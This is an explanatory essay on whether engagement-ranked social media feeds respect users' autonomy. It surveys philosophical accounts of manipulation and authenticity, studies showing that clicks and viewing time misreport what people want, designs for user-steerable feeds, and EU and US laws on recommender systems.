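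Graff admits that the examples are mostly illustrative, not comprehensive evidence that the harm occurs, and describes the findings on damage to self-esteem, one cell of the table, as somewhat inconclusive. This lack of evidence matters more than the asbestos comparison suggests. We can condemn exposing tenants to asbestos without examining each one because researchers have established that it causes cancer. Without comparable evidence about feeds, Graff's argument shows only that companies act wrongly if their algorithms create the risk, and that there is good reason to investigate whether they do. This is close to Graff's stated aim of identifying features of algorithms that should "ring alarm bells", even though some of the alarms may be false.

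### Authenticity

Brown asks whether recommenders help or prevent people from being their authentic selves. Authenticity has several dimensions in Brown's account, which concentrates on two.

Brown calls one aspect of authenticity volitional alignment, an idea taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, such as wanting to scroll, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. They are authentic in this respect when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and truly wants to paint. Brown argues that current recommenders often work against alignment because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires.

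The other dimension is self-understanding. The lawyer cannot act on what she truly wants until she knows what that is, and people often need help working it out. Brown imagines a mother whose brash son wants to be an oncologist. She asks him how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month.

Recommenders can prompt such questions too. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown also invents Hao, a man in his forties, married to a woman, whose bisexuality is no longer a prominent part of his life. His feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, and he begins to wonder what being bisexual means to him.

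Casey Doyle argues that people should not learn their own minds from algorithms. Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimates its wearer's mood from their tone of voice. Someone who says they are angry because of the band's reading has stopped making up their own mind. Brown agrees that this would be a mistake but denies that House or Hao made it, because they took the recommendations as a reason to ask a question and then answered it themselves.

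People can still draw the wrong conclusion, as another of Brown's invented users does. Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She decides she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because of the London neighbourhood where she lives, in which case she has strained her family ties to overcome a trait she never had. An explanation of why she was shown the content could have prevented the mistake.

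One journalist's experience shows that a feed can prompt self-discovery, but not how often. It is also hard to tell whether a feed has revealed an interest or created it. Brown can accept that uncertainty because people form some desires only when someone asks the right question. Alice's love of live music could have formed this way. A feed that showed her only what she asked for might never have led her to a choir.

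Brown's and Graff's different views of Alice's concert are therefore compatible. Alice may have learned something about herself from the advertisement, even though the system that sent it put many other people's plans at risk.

### A true reason at a weak moment

Suppose the advertisement truthfully describes the concert as excellent and the tickets as half price. It gives Alice a good reason to go, just when she is unusually ready to act on it.

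Using someone's feelings to make a reason count is sometimes acceptable. Noggle gives the example of a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight. In Graff's version, the listener has already decided, after long thought, to give a limited sum to protecting nature, and the speaker knows this. The vivid appeal then looks worse, even though it is still entirely true.

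Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that influence can be wrong even when it consists entirely of giving reasons. They describe Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. An acquaintance with strong views offers her sound arguments that she hasn't asked for. If the arguments come before Bertha has had time to think, they interfere with her own deliberation. If they come after she has made a firm decision, they may only cause her anxiety and self-doubt. A close friend might have the standing to offer such arguments, but an acquaintance probably doesn't.

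Something similar can happen online without anyone being tactless. A recommender could infer from Bertha's browsing that she is facing this decision and fill her feed with an influencer's videos about abortion or motherhood. The influencer gave reasons to a general audience, but the system delivered them to Bertha while she was deciding, regardless of who has the standing to advise her. The title of Marin (2024), *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, suggests that the fault may lie more with the setting than with the reasons. If so, the platform bears more of the responsibility than the influencer.

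For Alice, a lot depends on what the advertisement interrupts. On an evening when she had no plans, it would be useful. Graff considers adding a notice to the advertisement saying that her activity indicates an interest in more active evenings. If she thinks this over and agrees, she is clearly acting for a reason, though she may still be neglecting her French. But if she remembers the French and knowingly puts it off, it is hard to see any remaining objection to that one decision. The objection would have to be to a system that prompts her whenever she is least likely to remember the French.

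### Preferences people come to endorse

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "deferential wife" who puts her husband's wishes before her own because she grew up learning that wives should. She wants to defer and is content with that desire. Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to the options or expectations they live with. The fox in the fable forms one when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

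The deferential wife is a problem for any account based only on whether a person's desires agree with each other. Her first-order and second-order desires match perfectly, so she is authentic if volitional alignment is the only test. Graff argues that this alignment cannot be enough for autonomy, since the same upbringing may have produced both sets of desires.

Philosophers usually add what is missing in one of two ways. Procedural accounts depend on how the person came to have the preference and whether she could think about it freely at the time. Substantive accounts rule out some preferences because of their content, such as a wish to sell oneself into slavery. Graff's condition about good reasons is compatible with either, which makes it acceptable to more philosophers. But no one can use Graff's account to judge the wife's case without first choosing between them.

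Suppose a teenager has no particular ambitions, and for two years her feed shows her mostly successful influencers because she watches their videos to the end. She now wants to be an influencer and is happy that she does. The feed's influence alone isn't enough reason to dismiss her ambition, since everyone's ambitions come from somewhere. Callard's music student also comes to endorse her taste only after acquiring it, but she set out to acquire it, whereas the teenager never chose to want fame.

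The procedural approach seems better here. Banning certain ambitions would require specifying which ones, and there is nothing wrong with wanting to be an influencer. It makes more sense to ask whether the teenager would keep the ambition if she understood why the feed showed her those videos and had properly considered other ways to live. Brown's emphasis on self-understanding supports this test, although Brown doesn't apply it to this kind of case. However, Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that accounts of this kind struggle to distinguish the histories that destroy autonomy from the ordinary causes of what people want.

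### Ordinary advertising

The worry that it is wrong to create desires for profit is older than social media. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its targets to people beset by demons that gave them a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone or undermines their autonomy. Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power.

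How much ordinary advertising is wrong depends on the account. An advertiser does nothing wrong on Noggle's account if they believe what the advertisement claims and think the feelings it arouses are appropriate. Companies put up billboards because they influence people, so the condition that Pepp and colleagues add doesn't distinguish a billboard from a targeted advertisement. They have to rely on the other half of their test, that the influence bypasses rational decision-making, which an honest list of concert dates doesn't do.

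According to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, people saw older advertisements only when they happened to drive past them or turn the page, whereas platforms can place one in a feed at the moment when it is most tempting. It is uncertain how much this adds to their influence in practice. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of targeted Facebook advertisements before the 2018 elections in Texas, in which the advertisements had almost no effect on turnout overall, but those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts. Precise targeting may therefore have little effect on most people but still influence those whose concerns it matches.

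According to Graff, old and new advertising differ in degree. A poster at Alice's bus stop for the concert would have been there on her good days and her bad days, and she could have walked past it on her way home to study. An advertisement that appears when she feels insecure is harder to ignore, and it can return every evening. If it appeared only once, it did her little or no wrong.

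## Why clicks and viewing time misreport what people want

Graff's case against engagement-trained feeds offered little evidence that these feeds work against people's commitments. Some might be found in the data the systems learn from. A platform's engineers have to guess what Alice wants from what she tapped and how long she watched. If the guess is often wrong, a company could sincerely try to give people what they want and still fail.

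### One choice, many explanations

Economists use the term revealed preference for the common assumption that people prefer whatever they choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with older theories, which derived a person's choices from their preferences. Revealed preference theory starts with the choices and treats a preference as only a formal description of them.

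The economist Amartya Sen has criticized this idea since the 1970s. He argued that to learn what people prefer, we need more than the "mere observation of actual choices" and should also draw on introspection and discussion. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette. An onlooker can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

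Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone don't even show whether a person is consistent. A guest might leave the last slice of cake but take one if there were two. Her choices look erratic until we learn that she thinks it's rude to take the last slice.

Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference so that people always prefer what they choose. Hausman (2012) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer, who write that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Under that definition, a platform that claims to satisfy its users' preferences is claiming only that they click on things, which leaves open whether they are glad they did.

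In Brown's example, a user scrolling through a feed skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the cause. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye although he doesn't care either way, or although he thinks it a waste of time and would rather have seen the one he skipped or something else. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or his spouse may have started talking to him.

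Platforms have far more than twelve seconds of data, and some of these errors disappear in a large record. A talkative spouse interrupts videos of every kind, so those interruptions roughly cancel out. But a user who can't look away from videos he considers a waste of time will probably watch more of them tomorrow, and each repetition strengthens the prediction that he will watch. More data of this kind can make a platform very good at predicting what he will do without improving its estimate of his considered preferences, meaning what he wants on reflection.

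### An impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users, but which mistakes what they consume for what they want. They compare it to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

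In the model, two selves share each user. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one automatically. The reflective self weighs the platform against other ways to spend the time. It decides whether to open the app, but once a session has begun, it can end it only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. Four quantities determine what happens:

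- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, a session then works out as follows:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

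net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user sees 1/(1 − q) items before the reflective self has had enough, and each brings it a gain of v − W. The user then sees another p/(1 − p) items while only the impulsive self is still interested. The reflective self gets nothing from these and loses W on each.

In this invented example, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
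|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The very moreish feed and the feed of more lasting interest both produce sessions of eight items. A platform that measures only session length would count them as equally successful, although the user gets four times as much out of the feed of more lasting interest. If engineers keep raising p, sessions grow to ten items when p reaches five-sixths, and the user's net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the reflective self stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs until the user abruptly quits, which may be why some people who announce that they are deleting an account had been using it heavily.

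W affects the net benefit but does not appear in the formula for session length. Suppose Alice has the very moreish feed when she starts her Spanish course, and having something better to do in the evenings raises W from 1 to 1.2. Her sessions still average eight items, but her net benefit drops from 2 to 0.4. As long as she keeps opening the app, its record of her sessions doesn't show that she has taken up a new project or that she now benefits less from the feed.

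If the items that are hardest to stop watching are also more worthwhile, making a feed more moreish benefits users up to a point and harms them beyond it. But session length rises throughout, so a platform can't use it to find that point. Removing the profit motive wouldn't solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues note that an altruistic outsider who built a browser plugin to re-rank the feed based on the user's activity would face the same difficulty.

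The model proves that engagement doesn't always match benefit, but it doesn't show how often the two differ. It also assumes that what people want on reflection is what counts, which a defender of engagement data could dispute.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

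In one audit of Twitter, users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, a tiny difference compared with how much the ratings varied. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than when tweets appeared in order of time. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling angrier. A separate audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotional tweets.

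Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but largely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed, although the result might differ if the feed were drawn from more than about twenty tweets.

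The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the results are from Twitter in 2023, not X today. Participants also said only whether they wanted to see each tweet, and someone may want to see each of ten tweets but still wish she had closed the app after three.

### How much time people would rather not spend

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

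A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits for themselves, most of which they couldn't lift immediately. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. It is hard to see why they would pay for limits if they had been spending exactly as much time on these apps as they wanted.

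The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less weakened the habit, so they still used them 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To combine the two results, Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model in which giving in to temptation today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. They estimated that without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day. This is about twice the effect they measured directly, because the model includes the gradual build-up of habit. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as how habits fade, but most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

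People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Someone who spends two hours on Instagram may therefore regret almost none of that time or most of it.

These figures are six years old and come from the start of the pandemic, when people were using their phones more. Short videos have become far more popular since. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. People in the paid group reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. Better concentration would help someone learning a language, but the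 experiment didn't measure whether participants spent the time they saved on anything they had been meaning to do.

### Users who wish a platform away

People can also regret a platform without any lapse of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had real stakes, since the researchers could hold participants to the prices they named. These are the averages for people who used the platforms:

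| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The user quits after the other participants on campus have been asked to quit | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. A later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports why such users stay. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. To check that the students weren't simply hostile to technology, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, and only 5 percent wanted a world without them.

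The participants may not be typical even of other students. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people with doubts about social media may have been keener to join. Many participants also doubted that the campus-wide shutdown would happen. But those who thought it more likely valued it more highly, so this doubt probably weakened the measured result. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it would be surprising if nobody outside this group felt the same way.

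A student may think it over and sensibly decide to stay on Instagram because her friends are there, even though she would rather they all left. A perfect record of her considered choices would still make her look satisfied, because it would show only that she wants to be there as long as her friends are. Re-ranking her own feed wouldn't solve the problem, since her friends would still be on Instagram.

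### The case for trusting engagement

People can defend engagement data by appealing to respect for choice. Adults are entitled to decide how to spend an evening, and a designer who discounts their clicks has to rely on somebody's opinion instead. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender should refuse to show dieting videos to a person who asks for them, if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder. Reasonable people disagree even about that case, and the reasons to interfere with a taste for party clips are much weaker.

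Surveys have their own faults. Most users never fill them in, and those who do may describe what they wish they watched, such as documentaries, and overlook what they want when they come home tired. Answers also depend on the question. In the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for the app to disappear from campus for a month, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay and 57 percent would prefer a world without it. The two questions do ask about different things, but inconsistencies this large should worry anyone who plans to rank a feed by survey answers.

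Leisure is also valuable in itself, and hardly anyone's life plan is all work and study. About 42 percent of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The brief estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, compared with about $20 billion a year lost to self-control problems on social media.

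Finally, people can be wrong about what they want even when they reflect on it. Someone who plans their evenings on a Sunday can be too strict, and Alice would never have found her choir if she had kept to her timetable.

This defence is partly right. Allcott and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the time people spent on the apps had nothing to do with self-control problems, so viewing time is often a fair guide to what they want. The estimates of platforms' value are less reliable because, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, they assume that everyone else's use stays the same. A platform can therefore appear to be worth billions to its users even when most of them wish it didn't exist.

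Setting a limit is a choice too, and usually a more deliberate one than clicking, so respecting people's choices doesn't mean favouring clicks. The complaint about surveys counts against Milli and colleagues' ratings, but much less against experiments in which people locked their own apps or named prices they might have to pay. In those experiments, some of people's choices conflicted with others, and a platform that counts only clicks and minutes favours one set.

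Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to decide between them. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would still choose it in advance. Both kinds increase viewing time. On Sunday, Alice might allow herself an episode of a series after Tuesday's lesson but ask not to be shown party clips before it. On Tuesday evening, she would probably watch either.

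## Feeds that users can steer, and what the law requires of them

Alice could keep party clips out of her feed on Tuesdays if she could tell the system what she wants, or if its designers could infer it from better evidence than her clicks. Researchers have tried both approaches. European law requires the largest platforms to give users some choice over how posts are ranked, and in November 2026 EU regulators went further by objecting to TikTok's reliance on viewing time.

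### Putting stated wishes into the score

The least disruptive approach adds a term to the existing scoring formula. A platform asks some users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and weighs the predicted answers alongside likes and viewing time.

In the invented example of Alice's feed, the party clip scored 2.15 points and the language lesson scored 0.98. Suppose the model predicts an 80 percent chance that she would call the lesson worth her time, and a 30 percent chance for the clip. If the new term has a weight of 2, the clip still wins, by 2.75 to 2.58. If it has a weight of 3, the lesson wins, by 3.38 to 3.05. A platform can therefore ask Alice what she wants, predict her answer correctly and still show her the clip first, if it gives that prediction too little weight.

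Survey questions are the platform's, though, and Alice may want something that nobody thought to ask about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users write requests in their own words, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". Their formula has the same shape:

score = engagement score + w × (predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request)

A large language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but it would have to do so for every item on the platform. Carroll and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

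1. Language models invent a wide range of requests and rate how well various items fit them, which produced 220,000 training examples.
2. Two smaller models learn to turn requests and items into lists of numbers, so that multiplying the lists together approximates the rating.
3. The system computes the items' numbers in advance. A new request then needs only one run of a language model.

This needs little enough computation to use at the candidate stage, whereas most earlier systems of this kind could only reorder posts that the platform had already picked.

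Carroll and colleagues tested the method with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who spent eight minutes looking for something to watch with genre and decade filters, and another eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with requests higher for control (5.4 against 4.4), ease of expressing what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2) and satisfaction with the results (5.7 against 4.9). They marked 16 percent of the films as interesting with requests, against 14 percent with filters alone. This difference was not statistically significant, and 19 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

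Film enthusiasts are also an easy case, since they come to the site to choose a film. The researchers set w at 0.995, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would leave predicted engagement with almost no influence. A commercial platform might set it much lower. Platforms usually choose weights by showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. If they compare time spent in the app, it counts as a failure when Alice leaves to study because of her request.

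Large platforms have recently introduced simpler controls. TikTok added sliders for broad topics in 2025. In December of that year, Instagram launched Your Algorithm, which lists the topics it has inferred a user likes in short videos and lets the user add or remove some. Threads, which Meta also owns, followed in early 2026 with Dear Algo, where users post a request to see more or less of something and the feed adjusts for three days. All of these controls work by topic. Alice could ask for more Spanish, but she objects to posts about parties only when they appear before her lesson. Dear Algo's three-day adjustment is also too short for learning a language.

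### Exploring one's own tastes

Alice can only ask for what she already knows she wants. *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson, 2016) proposes recommenders that help people discover what they want. An ordinary recommender shows the items it is most confident a person will like, so neither the system nor the person learns much about the person's other tastes. The proposal adds lists of things the system predicts the user will hate, things for which it can't predict the user's reaction, things few people have tried yet, and things that divide people with similar tastes. When a user disagrees with the "hate" list, she corrects the system and may learn something about herself.

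The follow-up paper, *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, describes a planned experiment aimed at supporting people's aspirations as well as their exploration. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues applied the idea to news by explaining to readers the profiles a recommender builds of them.

Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, turn the profile into a map. Their program sorts the posts a person has liked into groups according to why the person reads them, such as research or relaxation, and the user can correct the grouping. Each group becomes a point on the map. Moving the cursor towards a point brings more posts of that kind into a feed on the social network Bluesky. A slider controls how much the person's general taste, such as a liking for a certain tone, matters everywhere:

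score = (match with the chosen spot) × (match with general taste)^γ

General taste has no effect when γ is 0, and its effect grows as γ increases. Alice could put the cursor on languages on Tuesday and move it halfway to concerts on Friday.

Choi and Lee tried the program on five researchers in human-computer interaction, who each used it for 15 minutes. One liked being able to let a niche interest appear only occasionally. Another, who was looking for something specific, wanted to select a single group and could barely see a difference between nearby spots on the map. A third suggested that a like should affect only the groups in use at the time. That would help Alice, whose Friday scrolling now changes what she sees on Tuesday. But a test with five interface specialists can't show whether ordinary users would bother with a map.

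Brown argues that feeds should be explainable as well as controllable. Telling someone that "users like you" enjoyed a post is no use unless the system also explains what "like you" means. The person may share habits with those users or only a postcode, and if both count, they need to know how much each matters. Some systems produce an explanation after the fact without revealing much about how the model works. Others use models simple enough to interpret directly. Brown acknowledges that nobody yet has the technical means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders well.

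Giving users control can also get in the way of self-discovery. If the BBC journalist Ellie House had chosen all her own playlists, Spotify would never have suggested the one that made her think about her sexuality. Brown proposes having the system tell users when they often engage with posts popular in a certain group and ask whether they want more. Some people may find this intrusive, particularly if they don't want a company to record that they resemble that group. One of the Letterboxd users kept her request vague to leave room for surprise.

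### Separating lasting value from impulse

Other designs require less of the user. They aim to serve the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which some researchers call "System 2", rather than the impulsive self, "System 1".

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. They assume that an impulsive session makes another visit likelier for a short while, and that a worthwhile session has a weaker but longer effect. In their model, each past session adds two terms to the rate at which a user visits:

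added rate after time t = α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of lasting value. Each α is the average number of extra visits that the session directly causes through that effect, and each β sets how fast the effect fades. For example, if time is in days, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0.1, then about 86 percent of the visits due to impulse come within a day. Only about 10 percent of the visits due to lasting value come that soon, and about half come more than a week later. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can recover the two effects from records of visits alone. It could then rank items by their lasting effect.

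This method has so far been tested only on artificial data. Its model also leaves out long-term addiction, although a habit can bring people back for years. People also return to platforms they dislike because their friends are there, as shown by the college students who wished Instagram would disappear from campus. Returning is better evidence of value than watching to the end, but it still requires inferring what people value from their behaviour.

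Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) point out in *Recommendation and Temptation* that worthwhile recommendations can fail too. One of them rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

Their model gives every item an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose whatever has the highest choice score, and the options include what they could do away from the platform:

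choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A lower λ gives temptation more weight in the choice. In this invented example, Alice's λ is 0.25. Her alternative to the feed on Tuesday is her Spanish lesson, which has an enrichment of 8 and a choice score of 4.25. Her alternative on Friday is a gambling app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 4.

| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment Alice gets on Tuesday | Enrichment Alice gets on Friday |
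|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Comedy in Spanish | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Documentary on Mexico | 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 (she studies) | 1 (she gambles) |

The documentary is the most enriching item, but Alice never watches it. On Friday the comedy is best, because it is tempting enough to keep her from gambling. On Tuesday the best recommendation is one she will ignore. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with nearly complete information should pick the item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment from whatever the user does if she turns it down.

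In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this rule beat recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives outside the platform were poor, even recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from something worse. The researchers also used real film ratings, but they had to invent the record of which recommendations people had seen and turned down. The method has not yet been tested with real users.

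It also needs information that platforms rarely have. To treat Tuesday and Friday differently, the system must know that Alice has a lesson on Tuesday and how much it matters to her. Anwar and colleagues suggest short surveys about what users do elsewhere. Even with the answers, a company that sells advertising would lose money by recommending things Alice ignores. Partly for this reason, Kording's *System 2 Recommenders* proposes that the University of Pennsylvania develop such systems, along with browser extensions and shared data that distinguish passing clicks from lasting value. The plan has no results yet.

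All these designs try to serve the preferences people have. Penalizing a system for changing those preferences is a separate proposal.

### Limits set in advance

An app can enforce a time limit without knowing what Alice wants to watch. The limit is a commitment device, a choice that makes it harder to change her mind later. If she decides on Sunday that the app will close after 20 minutes on Tuesday, she can't easily override that limit when Tuesday comes. Time limits are the best-tested of these designs, since they reduced people's use in Allcott and colleagues' trial.

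Most of those limits couldn't be lifted immediately. This is important because if Alice can dismiss a reminder with a tap, she has to make the decision again on Tuesday, in the middle of a session, when she is least likely to stick to it. A limit on minutes also applies equally to a Spanish lesson and a party clip, and Alice still has to make good use of any time it frees.

Platforms could suggest breaks themselves. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines with continued use, so that even good recommendations eventually fail to hold it. A recommender that learns when to suggest a pause can keep such a user engaged for longer. The user's and the platform's interests overlap only partly, because the model would suggest a break when Alice is getting bored, even though she needs one when her lesson starts.

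### Whether people would use the controls

The standard objection to steerable feeds is that few people will steer them. Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use existing controls, such as "see less often" buttons, and that these controls often don't work. Stray and colleagues report that many users see no value in the controls. People may ignore the controls and see no value in them because they often don't work.

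Brown replies that the evidence concerns only the controls platforms offer now, and describes more ambitious ones. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", independent services that rank a user's feed in place of the platform's algorithm. Alice could choose one run by a group of universities or a language school. Other researchers imagine a language-model assistant that talks to her about what she wants and fetches posts from every network, so that she might never need to open the apps.

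The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that people would use these tools. The participants in the Letterboxd and Tasteply studies used the controls because researchers had asked them to. Choosing a ranking service takes more effort than pressing a button, and people who scroll to relax may not want to make any. Controls that need setting only once are more likely to be used. Alice might answer one question about her goals when she joins, if the answer then affected her feed for months.

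The controls could still be useful even if few people used them. Those few may have the most to gain, since some people lose far more time to self-control problems than others do. But optional controls can't protect people who never open the settings.

Counting clicks on a control wouldn't show whether it makes people freer. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, suggests using the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychology questionnaire that measures whether people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience, and resist control by others. Researchers could compare average scores among users of different feeds. However, the index was designed to measure a stable trait, so it might miss the effect of a feed someone uses a few evenings a week.

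### What European law requires

The European Union's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties fall on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Five of its articles bear on feeds:

| Article | Platforms covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms generally | They may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions |
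| 27 | Online platforms generally | They must explain in plain language the main factors that determine recommendations, and any options for changing them |
| 38 | Very large platforms | They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 34 | Very large platforms | They must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being |
| 35 | Very large platforms | They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |

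Article 25 comes closest to addressing the philosophers' concern with manipulation. It doesn't require proof of intent, so there is no need to establish what anyone at a company meant to do. But it covers interface design, and a well-timed party clip may not count as part of an interface.

Article 27 entitles Alice to a general description of the recommender. From it she would learn that viewing time matters, but not why a concert advertisement appeared after the party photos. Article 38 lets her choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling her, usually one ordered by time or popularity. She still can't tell the system about her Spanish. Platforms can also make this option tiresome to use. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to the profiled feed after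 they had chosen the other one.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. A system falls under the main ban if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
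4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans could apply to chatbots as well as feeds, but they wouldn't help Alice much, since dropping an evening class is unlikely to count as significant harm. The high threshold is understandable, because a ban on everything that distracts people from their plans would cover most entertainment.

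### American laws on feeds for minors

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, and the states have concentrated on children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These are, roughly, feeds that select posts using information about the user or the device. Both laws exempt posts that the user has expressly asked for, so a teenager could still have a feed of the language teachers she follows. New York's law does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general completes detailed rules. Virginia instead passed a law in 2025 that limits children under 16 to one hour a day on each platform by default, though parents can change the limit.

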